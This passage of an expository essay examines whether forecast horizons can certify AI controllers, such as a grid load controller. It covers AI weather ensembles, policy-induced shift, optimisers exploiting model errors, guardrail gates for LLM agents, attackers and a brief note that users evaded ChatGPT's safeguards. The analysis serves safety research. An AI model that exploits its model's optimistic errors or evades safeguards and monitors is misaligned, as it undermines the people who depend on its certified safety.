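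The relation between spread and error holds on average over many cases, so it gives little assurance about any single case. Even in a large, reliable ensemble with normally distributed errors, the outcome differs from the ensemble mean by more than the spread on about a third of nights. The average can also hide a spread that is too large on some nights and too small on others. Suppose the spread is 4% every night, while the typical error is 3% on three-quarters of nights and 6% on the cold quarter. The root-mean-square error over the year is then 3.97%, which almost matches the spread, but on cold nights the typical error is one and a half times the spread. The test also provides no evidence about the relation in conditions that never occurred during it, such as the first winter with a new smelter.

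### Equal accuracy, different spread

The spread among forecasts can depend on the choice of model. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, compared Pangu-Weather, a neural network trained on 39 years of past weather, with ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of physics. They started both on 26 June 2021 and varied the starting state by the current level of uncertainty about it. Three days later, the average wind forecasts had similar errors in all their experiments, between 4.6 and 4.9 metres per second, with Pangu's slightly lower. But ICON's forecasts had 1.9 times the variance of Pangu's.

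Pangu's variance was growing at a rate that would have brought it to ICON's level in about seven more hours. Someone who estimated the prediction horizon from the spread would have made Pangu's longer by those seven hours, although its forecasts were hardly any better. This result comes from one starting date, and Selz and Craig did not design their ensembles to give reliable probabilities. The factor of 1.9 shows only that Pangu's ensemble was narrower than ICON's, not how far either fell short of the true uncertainty.

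Other evidence suggests that Pangu's forecasts are too narrowly spread on other dates too. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of three ways of varying Pangu's starting states, all of which underestimated the uncertainty of the forecast. The paper's own study compares five-day forecasts from four newer AI models trained to produce ensembles, using 50 members for each model, with the operational ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

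The newer models did much better on large weather systems. At scales of 4,000 km and above, one matched the ECMWF ensemble's spread from the start, and the other three began with too little spread but caught up within about 12 hours. At around 400 km, however, NeuralGCM-ENS began with less than a tenth of the ECMWF ensemble's variance and never caught up. A check on continental weather would therefore mislead an operator who cares about wind over one county. Chen and colleagues also used a single starting date, the same one as Selz and Craig, and compared the ensembles with another ensemble, so their results can't establish that the large-scale spread matched the real error.

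### The missing butterfly effect

Selz and Craig's main finding came from a second experiment, in which they shrank the starting differences to a thousandth of their normal size. If the barrier that Lorenz described in 1969 is real, such tiny errors should grow very fast at first, mostly in storm clouds. ICON reproduced this fast growth, but in Pangu the tiny differences grew about as slowly as the normal ones. After three days, their variance in Pangu was 3.1 times its starting value, five orders of magnitude below ICON's.

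In a model without the fast error growth, better measurements appear to extend the prediction horizon indefinitely. Pangu's runs would therefore suggest that weather has no limit of predictability. A backtest of its ordinary forecasts would not reveal the problem, because those forecasts are good.

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) repeated the test on six AI models with different designs. They shrank the starting differences in stages and recorded how long the spread took to reach a quarter of its maximum. In ICON, this time levelled off at 12 to 13 days. It showed no limit in Pangu or in Aurora, which is a much larger model trained on far more varied data.

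GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, showed a limit of about 15 days, but that limit depended on the computer's chip, so it isn't a property of the atmosphere. Differences between its forecasts grew quickly because of rounding errors and other numerical noise, not because of storms. When Selz and Craig ran it on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip, the noise shrank and the limit moved to about 17 days. Two other models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, lost their fast growth entirely when run on a different processor.

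Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms today's AI forecasts, because current uncertainty about the starting state is about ten times too large for the effect to dominate. They allow for exceptions in rare situations, such as heavy storms over North America. But it is dangerous to extrapolate from the model to untested conditions, for instance by using its ensemble to predict how much a better sensor network would lengthen the horizon.

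The training data may explain why small errors grow too slowly in some models. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained 12 neural networks of identical design on an artificial system with eight slow variables, representing large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. Half of the networks predicted the future and half the past, and they otherwise differed only in the variables and time intervals of their training data. In the forecasting network trained on only the slow variables, at the longest intervals, small errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the system itself. The forecasting network given the full data reproduced the fast growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

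They found the same trade-off in Pangu, which has versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days but had no butterfly effect. The 1-hour version showed something like a butterfly effect but made useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that networks trained on coarse data learn the average influence of small-scale events without their fast errors. A model with more realistic sensitivity to small initial differences can therefore make worse forecasts.

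Researchers disagree about whether conventional or AI models describe the atmosphere better. Selz and Craig trust the conventional models on this question because the AI models contradict each other and behave in physically inconsistent ways. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that disagreement with a conventional model does not by itself prove an AI model wrong. Nobody can settle this directly, because doing so would require two observations of the real atmosphere that differ by a thousandth of today's uncertainty.

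### A model that is slightly wrong

So far the forecasters have varied only the starting state. In *Laplace's demon and the adventures of his apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue that *structural model error* is a more serious problem than uncertainty about that state. A model has this error if its dynamics, the rules by which one state leads to the next, differ from those of the real system. A forecaster who is unsure of the starting state can still get reliable probabilities by running a perfect model from many possible states. They argue that this method fails when the model is nonlinear and even slightly wrong.

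A made-up system is enough to show how this happens. Let the state of the world be a position on a circle of circumference 1, measured from a fixed mark. Every step doubles the position, going round the circle as often as necessary. The model does the same but adds a small error of 0.002:

$$x_{n+1} = 2x_n \ (\text{mod } 1), \qquad y_{n+1} = 2y_n + 0.002 \ (\text{mod } 1).$$

The forecaster starts with an ensemble that extends 0.0001 on either side of the true position. After n steps, the ensemble extends 0.0001 × 2ⁿ on either side of its centre, but the centre is 0.002 × (2ⁿ − 1) away from the true position.

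| Step | Ensemble's reach on either side | Distance from its centre to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.030 |
| 6 | 0.0064 | 0.126 |
| 8 | 0.0256 | 0.490 |

After eight steps, every ensemble member lies within the same arc, which covers 5% of the circle, and the true state is on the opposite side. The forecaster handled the starting state correctly, but the ensemble gave the actual outcome zero probability from the first step. With a tolerance of 0.05, the ensemble's spread implies a horizon of eight steps, but the forecast stays within tolerance for only four.

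A wider ensemble that started with a reach of 0.002 would always include the truth, although by the eighth step it would cover the whole circle and be useless. But the forecaster would need to know how wrong the model is to choose 0.002. Running the model more often doesn't reveal this, because every run contains the same error.

Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 that the case against nonlinear models rests on an analogy. An artificial example shows that a small structural error *can* ruin a forecast, but the conclusion applies to a working scientific model only if it resembles the example in relevant ways. They argued that many climate projections differ from the example in important respects.

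The objection is fair, because a small error need not grow. If the circle's rule halved the position at each step instead of doubling it, an error of 0.002 per step would never add up to more than 0.004. The effect of an error also depends on what is being forecast, since a model that puts a storm in the wrong place may still get the average rainfall right. A small structural error is therefore not enough to show that a forecast is worthless. We also have to find out whether errors grow in the system being forecast, how fast, and in which quantities.

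The ensemble can't show on its own whether the model is right. For the grid, this is a much bigger problem for a horizon based on the ensemble's spread than for one based on a backtest. The backtest's 4.6% error at 24 hours includes whatever structural error the load model had during the two test years, whereas the 2.9% spread includes it only by luck. The backtest is weaker when structural error grows later, for example because the model has no term for electric cars and few customers owned one during the test but more buy them afterward.

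### Skill beyond thirty days

The circle also helps with a dispute over how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast to challenge the traditional limit of about two weeks. For 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state to bring GraphCast's forecast as close as possible to the weather of the following 14 days. This can be done only in hindsight because the method uses that later weather.

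Every forecast improved on the one from the ordinary starting state. Ten days ahead, the mean squared error fell by at least 77% and by 86% on average, which corresponds to a drop of about 63% in typical error. For 61 of the starting times, the fit used more precise arithmetic and covered 32 days. These forecasts were as accurate at 15 days as the ordinary ones were at five. They remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days, and some statistically detectable skill lasted until day 33.

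Vonich and Hakim think the most natural explanation is that large-scale weather really is predictable for that long. On the traditional view, small-scale errors grow so fast that no such starting state should produce a good forecast beyond two weeks. They suggest that these errors may affect the large scales only weakly, in which case the missing butterfly effect need not be a defect. The adjustments also look physically sensible. They are about as large as ordinary errors in the starting state. On average, they strengthen the circulation of air between the tropics and subtropics, and balloon measurements suggest that the standard weather record underestimates this circulation.

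Adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%, so most of the improvement did not come from a correction shared by all the states. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of this gap arises because Pangu accepts only some of the information in a GraphCast starting state. Vonich and Hakim concluded that the adjustments partly correct the starting states and partly compensate for GraphCast's own errors.

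In the circle example, a wrong starting state can compensate perfectly for the model's error. If the faulty model starts 0.002 behind the true position, the gap doubles to 0.004 in one step, but the model wrongly adds 0.002, which brings the gap back to 0.002. This repeats at every step, so the wrong model has an unlimited horizon in a world where any other error doubles at every step. Weather models are unlikely to allow such exact compensation, and earlier work on them found that a changed start can offset model error only for a limited time. Still, a good forecast found in hindsight doesn't prove that the starting state was right or that the world is predictable.

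Vonich and Hakim wondered whether they had fitted GraphCast too closely to the weather it was meant to predict. Altering a few pixels can change an image classifier's output, and the adjusted weather might work by triggering a similar weakness in GraphCast. They thought this unlikely because their method reduces errors instead of provoking them, ten times as much fitting hardly improved the results further, and a forecast has to match 56 weather states in a row.

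Vonich and Hakim's next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakened that defence. They left the starting states unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. Over ten days, this reduced the forecast error by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting states and 80% from adjusting both. A correction with only 90,112 adjustable numbers, about 0.25% as many as GraphCast has, worked nearly as well at ten days as changing the whole starting state. The same errors could therefore be attributed to the starting states or to the model, and how closely the adjusted forecasts fit the weather could not show which was responsible.

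They then used Pangu as a check, accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. With this restriction, changing the starting states alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, while the gain in Pangu rose from 14% to 21%. Most of the original improvement seems to have been specific to GraphCast. When they also corrected the model, the total gain rose to 75%. But that correction helped little from an ordinary starting state and made the fifth-day forecast 9% worse, so it may have been fitted to the particular case.

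Vonich and Hakim now say these results cast doubt on their earlier reading of the 30-day skill, and they leave open where a meaningful fit ends and overfitting begins. The experiments still show that GraphCast can follow a month of real weather from a suitable start. They don't show that this start was the true state of the atmosphere, or that anyone could have found it beforehand. Even if the optimistic reading is right, the experiments can't support a certificate without a way to find such a start beforehand, because the grid operator has to forecast tomorrow's load from tonight's measurements.

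### What the spread measures

An ensemble measures how sensitive a model is to the inputs or parameters that someone chose to vary. It measures how predictable the world is only if errors grow in the model as they do in reality. Pangu forecasts well, but small errors in it don't grow as they do in reality. An ensemble can measure how far the model is from reality only if someone compares its forecasts with outcomes.

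Using several different models helps only partly, since a mistake in one may not occur in the others. Testing in Pangu exposed adjustments that worked only in GraphCast. But Vonich and Hakim point out that errors shared by both models could still go undetected, and both were trained on the same reconstruction of past weather. In Selz and Craig's results, the AI models that lacked fast error growth, and so missed the butterfly effect, produced very similar maps of where the forecast was uncertain despite their different designs. Similarly, ten load models fitted to the same two years would probably all underestimate demand from heat pumps that customers installed afterwards. Designers of learned controllers face the same problem when they use disagreement between models as a warning.

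The operator can still use the ensemble to tell easier nights from harder ones. With the 24-hour ratio of 63%, a spread of 2% gives an expected error of about 3.2%. The operator has to check, on days not used to calculate that ratio, whether nights with a wide spread really do have larger errors. If they do, the certificate can have a shorter horizon on difficult nights. Both the scaling and the check use recorded outcomes, so a night on which all the forecasts agree adds nothing to the 730 days of evidence until the actual load has been measured.

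## Does the horizon hold once an AI acts on the model?

Human dispatchers ran the grid during the two-year backtest, so the 730 windows show only how well the load model predicts under human control. The operator needs to know its accuracy when an AI chooses the actions.

Up to now the controller has not affected the load. Suppose it can, because customers have agreed to let the operator switch off their electric water heaters temporarily in return for a discount. Dispatchers did this on a few winter evenings, with at most 50,000 heaters for half an hour. The load fell a little, and nothing noticeable happened afterwards. The AI searches thousands of schedules and finds one that no dispatcher tried, which switches off a million heaters from five o'clock until seven. In the model, this removes the evening peak. On the real grid, a million tanks of cold water start heating at seven, and the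 load rises to 9% above the forecast, outside the 5% band.

The probability of leaving the band, η, has changed, although the backtest contained no mistake and the proof still holds for every load inside the band. Researchers call this *policy-induced shift*, a change in conditions caused by a new policy choosing new actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, distinguishes it from ordinary drift in the environment because optimisation produces the shift. The shift also breaks exchangeability, since day 731 is the first day with the AI in charge.

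In the worst case, the old record guarantees little even if the AI acts almost as the dispatchers did. Suppose that in every situation, the probability distributions for the AI's and the dispatchers' next hour of actions overlap by 99%. Over 24 hours, the distributions of the days they might produce overlap by at least 0.99²⁴, or 78.6%. The other 21.4% could all be bad days, so an η of 0.4% under the dispatchers guarantees only that η is at most 21.8% under the AI. For a schedule that the dispatchers never tried, there may be no overlap, and then the record guarantees nothing.

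This calculation treats every unfamiliar action as a disaster, which is far too pessimistic for most actions. But an optimising controller also tends to make ordinary forecast errors worse.

### The schedule that looks best

A planner picks the schedule with the best predicted outcome. A schedule can look good because it is good or because the model's prediction is too optimistic, and the planner can't distinguish the two cases. The more schedules it compares, the more likely it is to pick one whose prediction is far too optimistic.

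Suppose the AI compares 100 schedules that would all produce the same evening peak. The model's errors in predicting the peak are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2% of load. For a schedule picked at random, the error exceeds 5% about 1.2% of the time. For the schedule with the lowest predicted peak, the real peak is on average 5.0% higher than predicted, and the error exceeds 5% about 46% of the time. With 1,000 schedules, the average error for the schedule with the lowest predicted peak is 6.5%. The model's accuracy has not changed, and a backtest on randomly chosen schedules would still find a standard deviation of 2%.

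The effect is weaker if the schedules really differ or if their errors are correlated. When the real differences are as large as the errors, the average underestimate for the best of 100 schedules falls to about 3.5%, which would still use up most of the tolerance.

A survey by Wang and colleagues describes several studies in which something like this happened to learned models. Planners that learned from a fixed record had trouble when they chose actions the record did not cover. One study, COMBO, found settings in which the models' uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to impair performance. Another found that a model's one-step accuracy need not correlate with the performance of a controller that uses it. The plans that a planner selects determine η, and the survey notes that good calibration on average does not prove good calibration for those plans.

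The survey is cautious about this evidence, much of which measures task performance in simulated environments and is therefore weak evidence about accident rates. Few of the works it cites measure both the model's confidence in its predictions about hazardous actions and the risk of the plans chosen from those predictions.

### Putting a measurement into the derivation

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) studies how far ahead a controller should trust a learned model, given that the controller will change its behaviour. The setting is reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from rewards. Each *rollout*, or run of a policy inside the model, starts from a state that the old policy really reached and follows the new policy for k steps, so k is a kind of prediction horizon.

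They wanted a guarantee that the new policy's real return (its total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step) is at least its return in this scheme minus some gap. Two errors determine the gap. The first, ε_m, is the model's error per step under the *old* policy, which they could measure on held-out data much as the grid operator runs a backtest. The other, ε_π, limits how much the new policy's choices can differ from the old one's in any state. With r_max as the largest reward and the terms collected, their worst-case gap is

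$$G(k) = \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + 2\varepsilon_\pi + k(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)\right].$$

The derivation of a horizon then goes as follows.

1. Lengthening the rollout from k to k + 1 steps lowers the first term in the brackets by γᵏε_π, because the scheme relies less on the old policy.
2. It raises the last term by ε_m + 2ε_π, because the model has one more chance to be wrong.
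3. Since γᵏ is never above 1, the increase is always larger. The best k is therefore 0, which means not using the model at all.
4. The culprit is ε_m + 2ε_π, a worst-case limit on the model's error under the new policy. Janner and colleagues measured that error instead. They trained a model on one policy's data, went on improving the policy, and tested the model on each later policy without retraining it. The error rose as the policies diverged, but it rose more slowly when the model had more training data.
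5. They replaced the worst-case limit with an estimate, ε_m′ = ε_m + sε_π, where s is the measured slope. An extra step now helps as long as ε_m′ is below γᵏε_π.

The slope decides the result. The table takes γ = 0.99, ε_m = 0.02 and ε_π = 0.10, which are invented values.

| Slope s | Model error per step under the new policy | Best rollout length k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (worst case) | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0 |
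| 0.7 | 0.09 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 69 |

This may be the clearest example of a derivation about horizons that uses a measured quantity. The bound is proven for any true value of ε_m′, but nobody knows that value before running the new policy. Janner and colleagues estimated it by assuming that the error grows linearly, with a slope measured near the old policy. In an appendix, they concede that the bound is hard to apply because training usually controls a model's error only on data from the previous policy.

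Better mathematics would not remove the need to measure. The paper's reply to reviewers, published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gives an example environment in which the original bound for full-length rollouts is nearly tight. A less pessimistic result therefore needs some fact about the particular environment, which the paper gets from an experiment.

The improved bound is also much more useful for choosing a horizon than as a guarantee. In the last row of the table, the gap falls from 2,000 times the largest reward at k = 0 to about 1,690 times at k = 69. With γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100 times the largest reward, so both bounds are vacuous. Janner and colleagues went on to build an algorithm that uses short rollouts but does not compute the bound.

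Janner and colleagues' results support short horizons. On a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule started with one-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps during training, though one-step rollouts alone kept much of the benefit. They judged the model accurate enough for 200 steps, yet policies trained on 200-step rollouts did worse than those trained on shorter ones. At 500 steps, the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. So a backtest could have given a horizon of 200 steps, which was too long for the optimiser to use well.

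They also found evidence against the most pessimistic view of exploitation. On the same robot, the trained policy's returns in the model closely tracked its returns in the real environment (itself a simulation). Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real returns. They suggest that short rollouts give a policy little opportunity to exploit the model's mistakes. This is encouraging for certificates that cover short horizons, but average return doesn't measure the chance of a rare breach.

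Later work no longer uses a single horizon for all situations. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) restricts each rollout to states where the model's uncertainty is low enough, and proves a similar improvement result for that region. A grid operator could likewise allow 24 hours for a familiar schedule and two hours for the million water heaters. But the horizon then depends on the model's own uncertainty estimate, and an ensemble can have low uncertainty and still be wrong about a schedule that was in none of its members' training data.

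### Forecasts as guardrails for AI agents

More recent evidence comes from language-model agents, which use software or control robots to carry out tasks. Some developers add a *predictive guardrail*, a world model that forecasts the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether relying more on these forecasts makes agents safer in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*.

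The study compared agents without forecasts, agents that could ask for one, and agents behind a gate that blocked any action with a bad forecast and made the agent revise it. Four language models served as the agent, and by default each made its own forecasts. The tasks were office workflows with rules about access and information, and simulated household chores. In the table, office scores, out of 100, measure how well the agent followed the rules, and household scores are the percentage of tasks it completed with confirmed safety.

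| Agent | Office: none | Office: optional | Office: gate | Household: none | Household: optional | Household: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

The gate improved rule-keeping for all four agents in the office, but in the household it helped only Gemini. Optional forecasts made two of the four office agents less safe. The gate also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) per office task, and GLM's task-completion score fell from 85.7 to 77.3.

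Zhao and colleagues then tested seven forecasting models at different horizons, up to six actions ahead in the office and three in the household. Several, but not all, detected a much smaller share of the risky actions beyond the first step, while their overall accuracy hardly changed. Some recovered at later steps. Accuracy can stay high while detection falls because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that never gives a warning is 95% accurate and misses every risky action. A horizon based on accuracy could therefore extend well past the point where the forecasts stop detecting danger.

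This test of predictions at different horizons used recorded runs, so it has the same weakness as the grid's backtest. For a prediction three actions ahead, the correct answer was whatever the agent in the recording went on to do. Once a gate blocks an action, the agent does something else, so the recording no longer shows what would follow.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues removed forecast error at the first step by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and giving the agent the observed result. With Qwen as the agent, the safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with ordinary forecasts. Knowing the result of each action did not prevent trouble later in the task. A gate that reversed every forecast, so that it let through what it should have blocked, scored 90.1 for safety. However, task completion fell to 13.7, and an agent that gets so little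 done has few chances to break a rule.

The study shows that testing forecasts on old runs is a poor substitute for observing what happens when an agent uses them. But its guardrails are language models that make predictions in words, without a verifier or a proof, so it doesn't show that a verified grid controller would fail in the same way.

### Drivers, traders and attackers

The water heaters respond to the controller mechanically. People may also learn how the controller behaves and change their own behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who grow more aggressive around autonomous cars, and they also expect the use of powerful AI itself to create unprecedented situations.

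The evidence is mixed on whether people drive differently around autonomous cars. *Artificial Intelligence in Traffic Systems* (2024) cites data from Waymo, which operates driverless cars, suggesting that people drive more aggressively when following one. It also cites a study in which drivers did not significantly change their safety margin when turning in front of an autonomous car, but felt more confident making the turn.

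*Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023) simulates how such a change could affect a plan. An autonomous car is merging into traffic ahead of a driver who at first slows slightly, and the car accelerates towards the gap. Three seconds into the run, the researchers make the driver aggressive, and the gap starts to close. Until that change, the driver's earlier behaviour was good evidence about the next few seconds.

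In markets, a forecast can change what it forecasts, a problem called *reflexivity*. Zidan and colleagues list it among the fundamental bottlenecks for world models in finance. A grid operator buys power from traders, so it faces this problem too. If the controller always buys reserve power when its forecast passes a certain level, traders will learn to hold back their offers until the forecast passes that level. Two years of prices recorded before the controller was in use would not show this behavior.

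Attackers are worse still, because they look for cases where the model fails. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Some attacks target the forecast itself. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which objects placed near a parked car caused a driving system to mispredict the car's motion and change its planned route, though the experiment did not include actual driving. Someone who controlled many hacked thermostats could wait for the evening when the grid had the least in reserve. An η of 0.4%, measured on days without attacks, does not bound the chance of a breach that evening.

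### Measuring under the new controller

Proponents can reasonably reply that the operator should measure the horizon while the AI is in charge. The operator could let the AI control one district, record the forecast errors, and extend its authority as the results come in. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes this as *staged deployment*, widening a system's use in steps so that there is never an extreme shift between evaluation and deployment. The algorithm of Janner and colleagues already does something similar, repeatedly retraining the model on real data gathered by each new policy.

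The new windows come from the right policy, including its tendency to pick flattering schedules. But the old windows no longer count towards η, so the operator needs another 730 clean days to return to a 95% limit of 0.41%, even if the days are independent and alike. A major retraining could restart the count. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI in physical systems, warns against presuming that evidence for one configuration remains valid after a material change. If every retraining counted as a material change, a controller that retrains every night would never have more than one day of evidence.

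Small steps reduce the risk of each change. If each new policy differs from the last by at most 0.01% in any hour's choice, the worst-case addition to η is about 0.24 percentage points per day. But moving from the dispatchers' habits to a schedule they would never have chosen takes at least 10,000 such steps, which would take 20,000 years with two years of testing at each step. The operator can take larger steps by measuring how fast the error grows as the policy changes, as Janner and colleagues did, but the safety of the next step then depends on a growth rate measured during earlier ones.

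Someone also has to bear the risk during the trial. Letting dispatchers overrule the AI is an obvious precaution, but it changes what the trial measures. If the AI proposes switching off a million heaters and a dispatcher cuts the number to 50,000, the quiet evening that follows is evidence about the AI and the dispatcher together. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained on the proposed action and the resulting outcome would link that outcome to an action nobody took. Removing the dispatcher later would change the policy again. A "shadow" trial, in which the AI only makes suggestions, carries little risk, but it can't reveal the surge at seven o'clock because nobody switches off the heaters.

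A district with 10,000 heaters might not reveal it either. The surge would be too small to disturb the national load, and traders would have little reason to study a controller that runs one town. These effects appear only when the controller has enough authority to cause serious harm. The operator could instead limit the AI to schedules that dispatchers have already used. This would keep the old record more relevant but give up much of the saving that justified buying the AI. Even then, the AI would favour the familiar schedules for which the model's predictions are too optimistic.

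Trials also end, while people go on adapting. Drivers might turn aggressive towards autonomous cars only years after a successful trial.

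## Can the horizon be derived instead of measured?

An operator who measures the horizon has to measure it again whenever the controller changes or the people around it adapt. Deriving the horizon from the system's equations might avoid this. Such derivations exist and the mathematics is sound, but they start from other quantities, which somebody has to measure or assume. They improve on measuring the horizon only if those quantities are easier to check.

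### The error-growth bound

Suppose that a model starts from the exact state of the real system, and let d(t) be the gap between the two after t days. Two things can widen the gap. The model's rate of change may be wrong, by at most ε per day. Once the two states differ, they may also move apart under the same laws, at a rate of at most L times the gap. L is a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how strongly the rate of change depends on the state. Together these give

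$$d'(t) \le L\,d(t) + \varepsilon, \qquad d(0) = 0.$$

The gap can never exceed the solution of the same equation with an equals sign, a fact known as Grönwall's inequality. Solving that equation gives the bound, and setting the bound equal to the tolerance τ gives the horizon:

$$d(t) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{L}\left(e^{Lt} - 1\right), \qquad H = \frac{1}{L}\ln\left(1 + \frac{L\tau}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

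In an invented system with L = 1 per day, ε = 0.001 per day and a tolerance of 0.1, the horizon is ln 101, or about 4.6 days. A model with ε ten times smaller extends it to 6.9 days. If L is really 1.5 per day, the original 4.6-day horizon falls to about 3.3 days. An operator who believed L was 1 and certified 4.6 days could then face an error of 0.68 by the end of that period, nearly seven times the tolerance.

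It is also unrealistic to assume that the starting state is known exactly. An initial error E₀ adds E₀eᴸᵗ to the bound, so an initial error of only 0.001 shortens the horizon from 4.6 days to 3.9.

The formula for H is a theorem, but its proof does not establish ε or L. The limit ε has to hold in every state the system may visit, including unrecorded ones. Data alone can give only a lower bound on L, because the rate of change may vary more steeply between two recorded states than the records suggest.

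Engineers can sometimes get both numbers from physics. Circuit laws and components' manufacturing tolerances limit how wrong a model of a power line can be. For the load, they would have to rely on data, and ε has to be large enough to cover influences outside the model, such as a televised football match.

For the load, ε has one advantage over H. The operator can check an hour-ahead forecast after an hour, and two years contain 17,520 such checks. But the derived horizon would be much shorter than the measured one. The average hour-ahead error in the backtest was 1% of load. Even if 1% were the maximum and L were zero, the bound would grow by 1% an hour and reach the 5% tolerance after five hours, whereas the backtest error took about 27 hours. The bound has to allow for every hourly error having the same sign, but in the backtest the errors partly cancelled.

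The derivation works much better when trajectories converge. If two identical transformers carry the same load and one starts ten degrees hotter, the difference shrinks. A negative rate of separation then replaces L, and the bound levels off. Suppose the difference shrinks at 0.3 per hour and the model's heating rate is wrong by at most 0.6 degrees per hour. The error never exceeds 0.6/0.3, or 2 degrees, and the horizon is unlimited for any tolerance above that. This assumes the operator knows the transformer's load.

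### A limit on the size of an unknown function

When engineers have no equation for part of a system, they often learn it from data. *Gaussian-process regression*, a popular method, fits a smooth curve to noisy observations. For every input x it gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the observations and larger far from them. With a chosen probability, such as 99%, the unknown function f then satisfies

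$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x) \ \text{ for all } x, \qquad \beta = B + \text{a term for the noise}.$$

If f is the system's rate of change, the largest value of βσ(x) can serve as ε in the error-growth bound. Unlike the raw data, the inequality covers inputs that nobody has tried. But it requires B, an upper limit on the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm of f. This norm tends to be larger for functions that are bigger or oscillate more rapidly.

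Fiedler, Menn and colleagues argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that nobody can currently derive a value for B from realistic engineering knowledge, except in trivial cases. Mathematicians can describe the norm in many ways, for instance as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation, but an engineer can't use any of these descriptions to turn knowledge of a machine into a number. Choosing a very large B to be safe can make the error band too wide to be useful, and it is hard to judge what counts as very large.

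Fiedler and colleagues tested what happens when B is wrong. They used SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a system by trying one setting after another and is supposed to avoid settings that perform below a safety threshold. They invented the performance function, so they knew its norm, and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times. With B set to the true norm and a permitted failure probability of 1%, no run included an unsafe setting. With B set too low, at 2.5, 1,338 runs did. When they instead fixed β at 2, a rule of thumb from earlier implementations, 2,862 runs did. As far as they knew, every previous implementation had used a rule of this kind, so the safety theorem did not apply to any of them.

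Their alternative, LoSBO, uses a safety rule that requires a Lipschitz constant L for the performance function and a limit E on the measurement noise, instead of the norm. If a setting's measured performance is y, any setting at distance r from it must have a true performance of at least y − E − Lr. With y = 10, E = 1, L = 2 and a threshold of 5, every setting within a distance of 2 is safe. This is certain if L and E are right.

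An engineer can at least understand a limit, L, on a slope. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physics or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge each case. Estimating L by experiment on the real system would not work here, because those experiments would have to be safe before L was known.

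Other researchers have tried to estimate the norm itself. Finite data generally give only an underestimate, because the standard fitted curve has the smallest norm of all the curves through the same points. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) therefore generate 1,000 random functions that fit the data and set B to one of the largest of their norms. In tests on 200 artificial functions, B was too low for two.

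Their guarantee assumes that the real function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. They concede that nobody has access to the real function's distribution in practice, and that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about the function. The method replaces a guess about one number with a guess about a distribution. This is probably an improvement because the estimate now depends on data, but the new guess is no easier to verify.

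Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, record how the norm of the fitted curve rises as they add points, then use a theorem about the shape of that rise to extrapolate to infinitely dense data. Their method requires noise-free measurements, the ability to sample without causing harm, and a function somewhat smoother than the usual error bounds require. An engineer who wants a fast learned copy of slow control software could meet these conditions, because the software gives exact answers and is safe to run on test inputs, but a grid operator can't sample the load that way.

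The problem therefore remains for systems observable only through noisy data. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) presents a new error bound for safe control that takes less computation, but the bound still requires an upper limit on the norm of the unknown model error.

### Sets that contain every possible future

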